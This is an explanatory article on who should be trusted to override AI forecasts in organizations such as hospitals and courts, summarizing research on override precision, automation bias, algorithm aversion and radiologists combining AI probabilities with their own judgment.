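# Who should be trusted to act on AI forecasts in high-stakes organizations

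## What it means to act on an AI forecast

An AI forecast is a probability or score that a statistical model gives for something not yet known. This may be a future event, such as a re-arrest or a war, or something already true but undetected, such as a disease on an X-ray. Hospitals, courts, police forces, welfare agencies, companies and governments use such forecasts in much the same way. The model produces a number, an overseer decides what to do about it, and the organization is responsible for the result. The overseer is the member of staff who sees the forecast and has the authority to follow or reject it.

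People in high-stakes organizations commonly consult a forecast before making a decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of Americans live in places where judges consult a risk score before deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Hospitals run early-warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One widely used system missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients, so its users had to rely mostly on their own judgment. In an older trial, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that suggested the best job programme for each unemployed client, and they largely ignored it.

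Whether the caseworkers acted wrongly depends on how good the suggestions were and how well the caseworkers could spot the bad ones. Overseers improve on a model when they correct its mistakes and leave the rest alone, but those who change correct answers do damage and may look just as conscientious. Laws that require a competent human overseer rely on organizations being able to tell these people apart.

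### From a forecast to a decision

If a model puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 20%, a doctor still has to know whether 20% is enough to start treatment. The answer depends on what each possible mistake costs. Call the cost of a missed case $C_m$ and the cost of a false alarm $C_f$. Treating a patient whose probability of sepsis is $p$ avoids an expected loss of $pC_m$ and risks one of $(1-p)C_f$, so treatment pays whenever

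$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) gives the same value for getting the most cases right. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10%, and the doctor should treat the patient even though the patient probably does not have sepsis.

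Budgets also set thresholds. An agency with fifty places to offer goes down the list of scores until the places run out. A risk score does not show whether acting on it would do any good. As Liu and colleagues point out, US courts use the same pretrial scores to decide on jail and on supervised release, which means electronic monitoring in one county and has meant counselling in another. A high chance of missing a court date does not show that monitoring or counselling would help.

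An overseer can depart from a recommendation without disputing the forecast. A judge may accept that a defendant has a 30% chance of re-arrest and still release the defendant, because the judge gives more weight to the harm of jailing someone who would not have been re-arrested. This disagreement is about how to weigh harms, so outcome records cannot settle it. Research on overseers mostly covers cases where the overseer thinks the forecast is wrong and outcomes can show who was right.

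### The four outcomes

Once a threshold has turned the probability into a yes or a no, every case ends in one of four ways.

| | Overseer follows the forecast | Overseer overrides the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Forecast wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

An override is any decision that departs from what the forecast recommends. Over-reliance is following a forecast that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes these definitions as standard in the field. Here, "right" and "wrong" apply to the recommendation, since a single re-arrest cannot disprove a forecast that gave a 30% chance of re-arrest.

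Over-reliance means following an AI's output when it turns out to be wrong. A doctor who follows a model with an excellent record therefore over-relies each time the model is wrong, even though the doctor may have reasoned well. The terms for errors in reasoning are automation bias, which is giving an AI's output more weight than it deserves relative to one's other evidence, and automation neglect, which is giving it less.

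Override precision is the share of a person's overrides that turn out better than following the forecast. In the table, it is the number of correct overrides divided by the total of the right-hand column. The usual reason to hope for high precision is that the person may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. For example, a nurse may have watched a patient refuse food all morning, while the model may have only the blood tests. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If a calibrated overseer feels 80% sure about each of a hundred overrides, about eighty should be correct. Similarly, about a fifth of the events that a calibrated model gives a 20% chance should happen.

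The table doesn't show what the overseer thought before seeing the forecast. Someone who follows a correct forecast may have weighed it carefully or may have already agreed with it. To distinguish these cases, 20 of the 22 experiments had people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's.

### Meehl's question

Psychologists were debating this when AI barely existed. In 1954, Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' judgments with simple formulas. About 20 such comparisons existed at the time, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), and the formula did at least as well as the expert in every one. In the oldest, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each Illinois parolee had. Three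 prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting which men would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting which would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

By 1996, 136 studies had compared experts with formulas. The formula did clearly better in 64, the expert did clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how experts fared against the formula. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more.

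Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that the finding that formulas predict at least as well as experts is close to true by definition. Anyone working only from recorded data has to make the same prediction for everyone whose data are identical, and the prediction that scores best on average depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A good formula estimates this rate directly, so an expert with the same data can at best match it. The expert can do better only by using information outside the data, as in Meehl's example of a man who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Recht adds that the argument covers only questions with a short list of possible answers, machine-readable data and scoring by averages, and that formulas become less accurate as populations change.

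Meehl compared the expert with the formula, but a modern overseer has both. When clinicians protested that they, too, used both, Grove and Meehl replied that this doesn't settle the question, because the two methods often disagree about a case and somebody then has to choose one. But a person who is worse than the formula overall might still choose well in those disagreements. Meehl proposed a way to check on the last page of his book. If a clinician insists that a patient is different, he wrote, the thing to do is "to study the success frequency of the clinician's guesses when he asserts" it, which means measuring the clinician's override precision.

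### When overriding pays

Suppose an algorithm gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and is right in 850, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. An overseer corrects 40% of the 150 errors, or 60 cases, but wrongly overrides 5% of the 850 correct answers, or 42.5 cases on average. The net gain is 17.5 cases, which raises accuracy from 85% to about 86.8%. If the overseer wrongly overrides 10% of the correct answers instead, that adds 85 errors while correcting the same 60, and accuracy falls to 82.5%.

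In general, let $a$ be the algorithm's accuracy, $c$ the catch rate (the share of its errors that the overseer overrides) and $f$ the false-override rate (the share of its correct outputs that the overseer overrides). Accuracy after oversight is

$$a + c(1-a) - fa,$$

which exceeds $a$ only if

$$f < c\,\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

For the algorithm that is right 85% of the time, the limit on the false-override rate is $0.4 \times 0.15/0.85$, or about 7%. For one that is right 95% of the time, it is about 2%. The more accurate algorithm leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil, so an overseer has to be much more careful to avoid doing harm. The person who helped the 85% algorithm, with a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 5%, would lower the accuracy of the 95% algorithm to about 92%.

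The same rule can be stated in terms of override precision, the share of overrides that are right. Override precision is $c(1-a)$ divided by $c(1-a)+fa$, which exceeds one half exactly when $c(1-a)$ exceeds $fa$. So with two options and equally serious errors, overriding raises accuracy if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, precision is 59% when the overseer helps and 41% when the overseer harms. With three or more options, the required precision is a little lower, because an override can replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which deals with software that selects among AI answers, therefore subtracts the number of right answers that overrides make wrong from the number of wrong answers they correct. If 40 overrides in 100 correct a wrong answer and 30 replace a right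 one, accuracy rises even though precision is only 40%.

The share of overrides that must be right shifts much further when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the hospital where a missed case of sepsis is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who treats a patient the model would have left alone gains nine units when right and loses one when wrong, so these overrides do more good than harm if more than one in ten is right. A doctor who withholds treatment the model recommends must be right more than nine times in ten. A single precision figure for both kinds of override could hide that one kind helps patients while the other harms them.

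Human overrides sometimes lower accuracy and sometimes raise it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives case counts from seven clinical studies, which can be used to calculate override precision, the share of overrides that were right. In 1,548 readings of knee MRI scans, radiologists overrode the AI 452 times and were right 203 times, a precision of 45%. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In 10,580 readings of video clips of bowel lesions, endoscopists overrode the AI 1,623 times and were right 1,199 times, a precision of 74%. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

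The radiologists caught 66% of their AI's errors, while the endoscopists caught 42%. The radiologists still did worse overall because they also rejected 20% of their AI's correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the endoscopists. These results don't show that endoscopists are better overseers as a profession, because the knee AI was simulated and the endoscopists were already more accurate than their AI before they saw its advice.

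In four of the seven studies, including the knee study, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts seem to show that clinicians more often rejected the AI's right answers than accepted its wrong ones. In the knee study, the radiologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times and kept a wrong answer against the AI's right one 238 times. The other three studies have the same imbalance.

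People also reject correct AI judgments outside medicine. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to tell lies from truth were right 76% of the time, although they had help from a model that was right 90% of the time. They must have rejected at least 15% of the model's correct judgments, even if they caught none of its errors.

A person's catch rate can also change. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained reviewers checked matches from commercial face-recognition software. At the strictest security setting, where false matches are rarest, the share of them that reviewers caught fell by more than half. If that holds elsewhere, better algorithms leave the overseer with fewer errors to catch, and the overseer catches a smaller share of them. Halving the catch rate in the 95% example lowers the limit on false overrides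 from 2% to 1%.

### Who might be trusted

The catch rate and the false-override rate each combine two abilities, being right on one's own and knowing when to defer to the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates them with a simple model, which assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's and that people override only when they disagree. Under these assumptions, the catch rate is the person's own accuracy times the chance of rejecting bad advice, and the false-override rate is the person's own error rate times the chance of rejecting good advice.

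If a person who is right 80% of the time unaided overrides the algorithm in half of all disagreements, whether its advice is good or bad, the catch rate is 40% and the false-override rate is 10%. Accuracy is then the 82.5% in the example, midway between the person's 80% and the algorithm's 85%. If the same person rejects only a quarter of the good advice they disagree with, the false-override rate falls to 5% and accuracy rises to 86.8%. The helpful and harmful overseers in the example can therefore be equally expert. More expertise also helps, but an expert who is right 90% of the time and still overrides the algorithm in half of all disagreements would raise the accuracy of an 85% algorithm to 87.5% and lower that of a 95% algorithm to 92.5%.

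The most expert person is an obvious candidate for the final say, because experts are the most likely to have private information and they impose fewer errors of their own on the algorithm's forecasts. However, Grove and Meehl found that experience and training hardly mattered, although they studied experts who were competing with a formula, not overseeing one.

Authority to act on a forecast could instead go to people who know the limits of their own judgment, whatever their rank. Campagner and colleagues link good decisions about overriding an AI to "metacognitive sensitivity", the ability to sense when one's own judgment is reliable, but they warn that well-placed confidence alone does not guarantee good overrides. An organization would have to test for this ability, since a CV won't show it.

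Perhaps no individual should decide whether to act on an AI forecast. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had online workers predict whether defendants would break their release terms, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect. Workers on their own scored 0.72. Those who made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and could then revise scored 0.77, and the algorithm alone scored 0.80. Another group saw the algorithm's prediction only when it was closer to the truth than their own (the experimenters knew the outcomes), and scored 0.83. Without that selection, an organization would do better on these scores to use the algorithm alone, because the workers could improve on its predictions in some cases but mostly could not tell which ones.

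The last candidate is an institution that checks individuals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that oversight can introduce errors and can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them real power to do so. It proposes several layers of oversight: someone who corrects single outputs as they appear, others who watch for patterns over weeks and can retrain the model or redesign the job, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. Such an institution could keep the record that Meehl asked for and withdraw the right to override from people whose overrides fail. It would need to learn how cases turned out, which is often hard. For example, a court never finds out whether a defendant it jailed would have committed a crime if released, a problem researchers call selective labels.

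We cannot choose among these candidates from laboratory experiments alone. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, many of whom had no expertise in their tasks, so the evidence has to come largely from professionals doing their own jobs.

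## Who accepts algorithmic advice and who rejects it

Most experiments on algorithmic advice measure whether people take it, and fewer measure whether taking it makes them more accurate. Of the two best-known papers, the first found that people avoid good algorithms, and the second found that people listen to algorithms more than to other people. Both effects appear to be real, but they come from different comparisons, and neither paper shows who is good at overriding an algorithm.

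### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's performance from the same facts.

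The first study randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true answers. A second saw the model's predictions and the true answers, a third saw both their own predictions and the model's, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten new applicants.

People who had seen a model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though it would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Across five studies with 2,367 participants, 741 people saw the model's predictions alongside a human's. The model did better for 610 of them, but those 610 were still among the least likely to bet on it. The result was the same when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task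 in which their average error was almost double the model's.

People seem to hold mistakes against a model more than against themselves. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 among people who had no practice and 2.5 among those who had watched it make predictions. Confidence in their own predictions fell from 2.7 to 2.5 among people who had seen their own predictions miss, a drop that could be due to chance. Most people who were equally confident in both chose their own predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues named this pattern algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that is at least as accurate.

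In the earlier studies, participants had to hand over every decision or none, whereas an overseer can usually decide case by case whether to follow a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) relaxed this rule in three further studies by letting some participants adjust the algorithm's forecasts. These participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. This held even when they could make only very small adjustments, so people seem to care more about having some control than about how much they have.

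People who could adjust the algorithm did better because more of them used it. The result doesn't show that their adjustments were any good. An organization might have to let staff make small adjustments to get them to use a forecast at all, and a tight limit on those adjustments also limits the damage from bad ones.

### Weight of advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used a finer measure than a choice between person and machine. People made an estimate, saw some advice and could then revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

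$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}.$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it. Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds and then sees advice of 163 pounds. If their final answer is 152, they moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45. A final answer of 149 gives a weight of 0.30.

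In the first experiment, 202 people guessed how much a man weighed, and all saw the same advice. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and was one pound off. People who read that it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, and people who read that it came from other participants gave it 0.30. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26).

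Logg and colleagues used the term "algorithm appreciation" for people's tendency to give advice more weight when they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. On average, the 119 researchers who predicted the results of the attraction experiment expected people to favour the human advice instead.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In another experiment with 671 people, the human advice was the guess of one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. The best weight for the human advice was about 0.5, because averaging one's own guess with one other person's is usually best. The best weight for the algorithm's advice was close to 1, because one more guess adds almost nothing to 314. People gave the human advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice 0.34, so they underweighted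 both, but the algorithm's advice by much more.

Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task from the earlier aversion experiments, but without showing anyone how the algorithm had performed. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Part of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore a preference for one's own opinion, and an overseer always compares the algorithm with their own opinion.

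### The national security professionals

The paper's fourth experiment matters most for high-stakes organizations. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly as government employees or contractors. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the chances of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. Each person then saw advice described as coming from either an algorithm or other people. For the three forecasts, the advice was actually the average from a public forecasting tournament.

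The online workers again gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the online workers were more accurate when it was labeled as algorithmic. Logg and colleagues concluded that the professionals' reluctance to use the advice had made them less accurate.

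The sample is large enough to support the first of these claims. The analysis of advice-taking included 61 professionals and 282 online workers, and the groups differed by 0.6 standard deviations, far more than chance would produce. However, the groups also differed in other ways. All but three of the professionals were men, and the professionals were seven years older on average. Not all of them forecast for a living, either. They averaged 3.7 on a scale of how often they made forecasts at work, from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"), compared with 2.3 for the online workers.

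It is less certain that professionals treat human and algorithmic advice alike. If about 30 professionals saw each label, human or algorithmic, a gap as large as the one in the first weight-guessing experiment would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten. The test of whether the label mattered less to professionals than to online workers gave a p-value of 0.025, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

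The claim about accuracy is the weakest because it rests on three events, a problem that recruiting more professionals would not have fixed. The paper scores each forecast with a Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on the sanctions. It had given the sanctions a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline. The advice averaged 0.68, worse than the 0.50 that anyone would have averaged by answering 50% to all three questions. On the sanctions question, everyone who had started above 12% lost accuracy by moving towards the advice. If the sanctions had come a week later, after the deadline, the advice would have averaged 0.18 and ignoring it would have looked much more foolish.

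Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse. The security professionals are weak evidence that expertise makes people neglect good advice, but this experiment also supports the idea.

### When an expert should discount advice

Ignoring advice is sometimes correct. Suppose that a person and an adviser are both right on average and that their errors are unrelated. If $e_p$ is the typical size of the person's errors and $e_a$ the typical size of the adviser's, the most accurate compromise gives the advice a weight of

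$$w = \frac{e_p^2}{e_p^2 + e_a^2}.$$

Two equally accurate judges should average their estimates, which is why the benchmark for weight of advice is 0.5. An expert whose errors are half as large as the adviser's should give the advice a weight of only 0.2, so a low weight does not prove arrogance.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the expert's errors are unrelated to the algorithm's. An expert with only the algorithm's data shares its errors and, as Recht argued, can at best match it, so that expert should adopt the advice completely. At the other extreme, an expert who has private information and has already made good use of everything in the algorithm's data has nothing to learn from the advice and should give it no weight. Most professionals are somewhere in between. A caseworker may know that a client has just lost their home, while the algorithm estimates more accurately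 how much a missed appointment matters.

Security professionals may well have private information about sanctions, but any they had seems not to have helped. They were no more accurate than the online workers when both groups received advice labeled as human, though three questions are too few to rule out a benefit. An organization could test this more directly by recording its experts' forecasts before they see the algorithm's, then checking whether combining the two is more accurate than the algorithm alone.

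### A little experience with AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested the role of knowledge about AI, as distinct from knowledge of the subject, among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Sweden, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could keep or change their answer. Whether the suggestion was right was random.

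People with the least AI background leaned slightly towards rejecting the AI's advice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an AI's bad advice, was worst among people with a little background and lower among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something overestimate how much they know. People with the least background did not necessarily make better decisions overall than those with a little, because they more often rejected good advice.

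The scale combined how much people had heard about AI, how much they had used it and whether they could answer two factual questions about it. The questions counted for only a fifth of the score, and just 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both correctly. The people at the top of the scale were mostly those who had used AI and heard a lot about it, so a top score does not indicate expertise.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. The cadets had more AI background and switched their answers in 6.5% of cases, compared with 11.6% for the other group. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, but whether the adviser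 was an AI or a person made little difference. The comparison group barely reacted to either the adviser's testing status or whether it was an AI or a person.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better judgment. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. In the practice rounds, before any advice appeared, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the comparison group, which was hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. Attention to testing is a good habit in an officer, but it could not help the cadets spot wrong suggestions here, because the note about testing was unrelated to whether the suggestion was right.

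### How the findings fit together

Many of the results conflict because studies compare algorithms with different alternatives. People tend to prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's when they have not seen either perform. The preference shrinks when the alternative is their own judgment, and it can reverse once they have seen the algorithm fail. Even people who like the algorithm's advice often give it less weight than its accuracy justifies.

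Whether people accept AI advice also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they saw it as more capable at the task and did not think the task called for attention to the individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. A doctor may therefore be less willing than a warehouse manager to accept an equally accurate forecast, because patients seem to need individual attention.

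These averages combine very mixed results. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the effect in a new study of the kind most favourable to AI would have an 80% chance of falling between a mild preference for humans (0.14 standard deviations) and a strong preference for AI (0.67). The two factors also describe what people believe about AI, so they can predict whether staff will welcome a forecasting tool but not whether the tool is worth using.

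The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes another meta-analysis, which found that bystanders, who only rate advice, judge human and AI advice about equally. People who have to act on the advice generally prefer it from a human, but less so when the decision has little to do with them personally. An overseer has to act, but the consequences usually fall on a patient, a defendant or a client. It's hard to say whether having to act or having little personal stake would influence an overseer's preference more, and studies of consumers choosing for themselves can't show which.

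*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that people have no general tendency to trust or distrust algorithms. Several of the experiments suggest that people accept or reject algorithmic advice because of concerns about control and blame. In one by Ivanova-Stenzel, participants underused both human and AI agents that were clearly better than they were, which suggests they were reluctant to give up the decision to anyone. Allen and Choudhury found that experienced workers avoided algorithmic advice more than less experienced workers did, because they felt more accountable for the results of bad advice. But Hüholt and Szech found that people handed moral choices to an AI more often than to another person, apparently because it let them shift responsibility.

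Accountability can therefore make an expert more or less willing to follow the AI, depending on whether doing so exposes them to blame or shields them from it. It probably does not explain the behavior of the security professionals in the earlier experiment, whose only stake was a chance to win an iPad. They may simply have been confident in their own judgment.

Irlenbusch also describes cases where disagreeing with an algorithm improved the outcome. Wang and colleagues found that people improved loan evaluations when they corrected bad algorithmic recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the case. Other people disagree for worse reasons, such as managers who override a forecast to serve their own aims. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes doesn't necessarily put people off permanently. Filiz and colleagues found that forecasters became less averse to using an algorithm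 as they learned from feedback how their own record compared with the algorithm's.

### Teachers who disliked AI and deferred to it

Most studies in this area measure whether people accept good advice. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek schoolteachers would correct bad advice. Each teacher saw a student's answers, a list showing which of them were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh, and the other half saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too generous. Each teacher read that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark, and then entered their own.

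When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought an AI had. That difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of the gap under the human label. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and counties, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of half a point in either direction.

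Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, explained the result in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings only partly support this explanation. They rated the human grader as more able than the AI whether the mark was harsh or generous, although the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying those choices.

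The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they do not support the idea that the most technically confident person makes the best overseer. They also appear to conflict with the nine-country experiment, where automation bias declined among people with the most AI background, though that experiment measured experience with AI rather than confidence with technology.

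The teachers deferred even though they did not favor AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average belief that an AI could grade fairly was 0.03, and their average willingness to let it grade was −1.03. In the aircraft task, the cadets were more excited about AI than the comparison group but changed their answers less often. The *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis also found a stronger preference for AI in what people said than in what they did. An organization that surveys its staff about their trust in AI will learn little about which of them will accept a bad forecast.

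### Acceptance and accuracy

How people act on AI advice is more informative than their attitudes to it, but even a record of who follows the AI doesn't show who overrides it well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. In some rounds, participants saw a judgment by GPT-4, a language model. The experimenters chose the cases so that GPT-4 was right in 80% of them. The results below come from the rounds without AI and those that showed the AI's judgment without an explanation. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

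| | Tutors | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Share of the AI's errors they overrode | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Share of the AI's correct judgments they overrode | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Override precision | 29% | 31% |

The tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes than the public did, but they also rejected more of its correct answers, which were four times as common as its mistakes. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI. Chen and colleagues describe this as experts relying too little on AI and novices relying too much. But the tutors were hardly experts at this task, since without help they were no more accurate than the public.

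About 30% of overrides were correct in both groups. The public did better only because they overrode the AI less often, which helped only because the AI was good. If both groups had kept the same habits with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time, the tutors would have been more accurate.

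## Radiologists given AI probabilities

Radiologists are a better test of expert oversight than the tutors who judged praise, because they read images for a living and often know things about the patient that the AI does not. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients, sometimes with an AI's probabilities beside the image. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average.

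### The experiment

In the experiment's four conditions, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give a probability and recommended for or against treatment or follow-up.

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It received only the image, so only the radiologists had access to the clinical history. Before starting, the radiologists studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to answer questions about the tool correctly. In a closing survey, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate, so outright distrust probably does not explain much of the results.

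Most of the radiologists read each patient once. A group of 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. Another 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. With these two groups, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without AI help.

Agarwal and colleagues also needed a standard for judging accuracy. Many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients who already look ill, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, to read every case with its clinical history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with this panel,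 which could make the same mistakes as the participants. The comparison was also harder for the AI because it did not receive the clinical histories that the panel used. The main results stayed the same when the researchers used the other participants' opinions as the standard, or kept only the cases on which the panel clearly leaned one way.

### Where AI help worked and where it did harm

The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Agarwal and colleagues compared readers by AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the radiologist's opinion and the AI's probability scored 0.88, so the radiologists'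 opinions contained information that the AI's probabilities did not.

When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their answers came no closer to the panel's. Seeing the clinical history brought their answers 4% closer to the panel's. AI help also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its probability improved the radiologists' answers. When its probability was in the middle of the range, they did worse than without it. Too few X-rays had an AI probability above 80% to show what happens when the AI is confident that a finding is present.

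AI help also improved answers when the radiologist had been unsure and harmed them when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent. This pattern is less certain than the earlier one because people's answers vary from one reading to the next. Someone who gave an extreme answer the first time will tend to give a milder one the second time, with or without an AI. If the extreme answer was right, the milder one looks like harm caused by the AI. Sorting cases by the AI's probability avoids this problem because the AI gives the same probability each time.

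Extra information should never hurt someone who uses it perfectly, since they could always ignore it. Middling AI probabilities hurt the radiologists' performance, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's assessment with their own incorrectly.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The correct way to combine evidence is easiest to see using odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among people with the condition than among people without it.

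Suppose 20% of patients like this one have the condition, and the radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. The AI also gives 50%. If its estimate is based on the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will multiply the odds by 4 again, to 4:1, and report 80%.

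An answer of 80% would be right if the AI had detected something else, such as a subtle change elsewhere in the lung that also multiplied the odds by 4. Two opinions of 50% can justify a belief of 80% because each is a rise from 20%, and two separate reasons for a rise are stronger than one. The radiologist cannot tell from the AI's number alone whether it rests on separate evidence.

To measure what the radiologists did, Agarwal and colleagues adapted a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. Let $q$ be the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI, $p$ the probability afterwards, and $L$ the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction. Then

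$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log L + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

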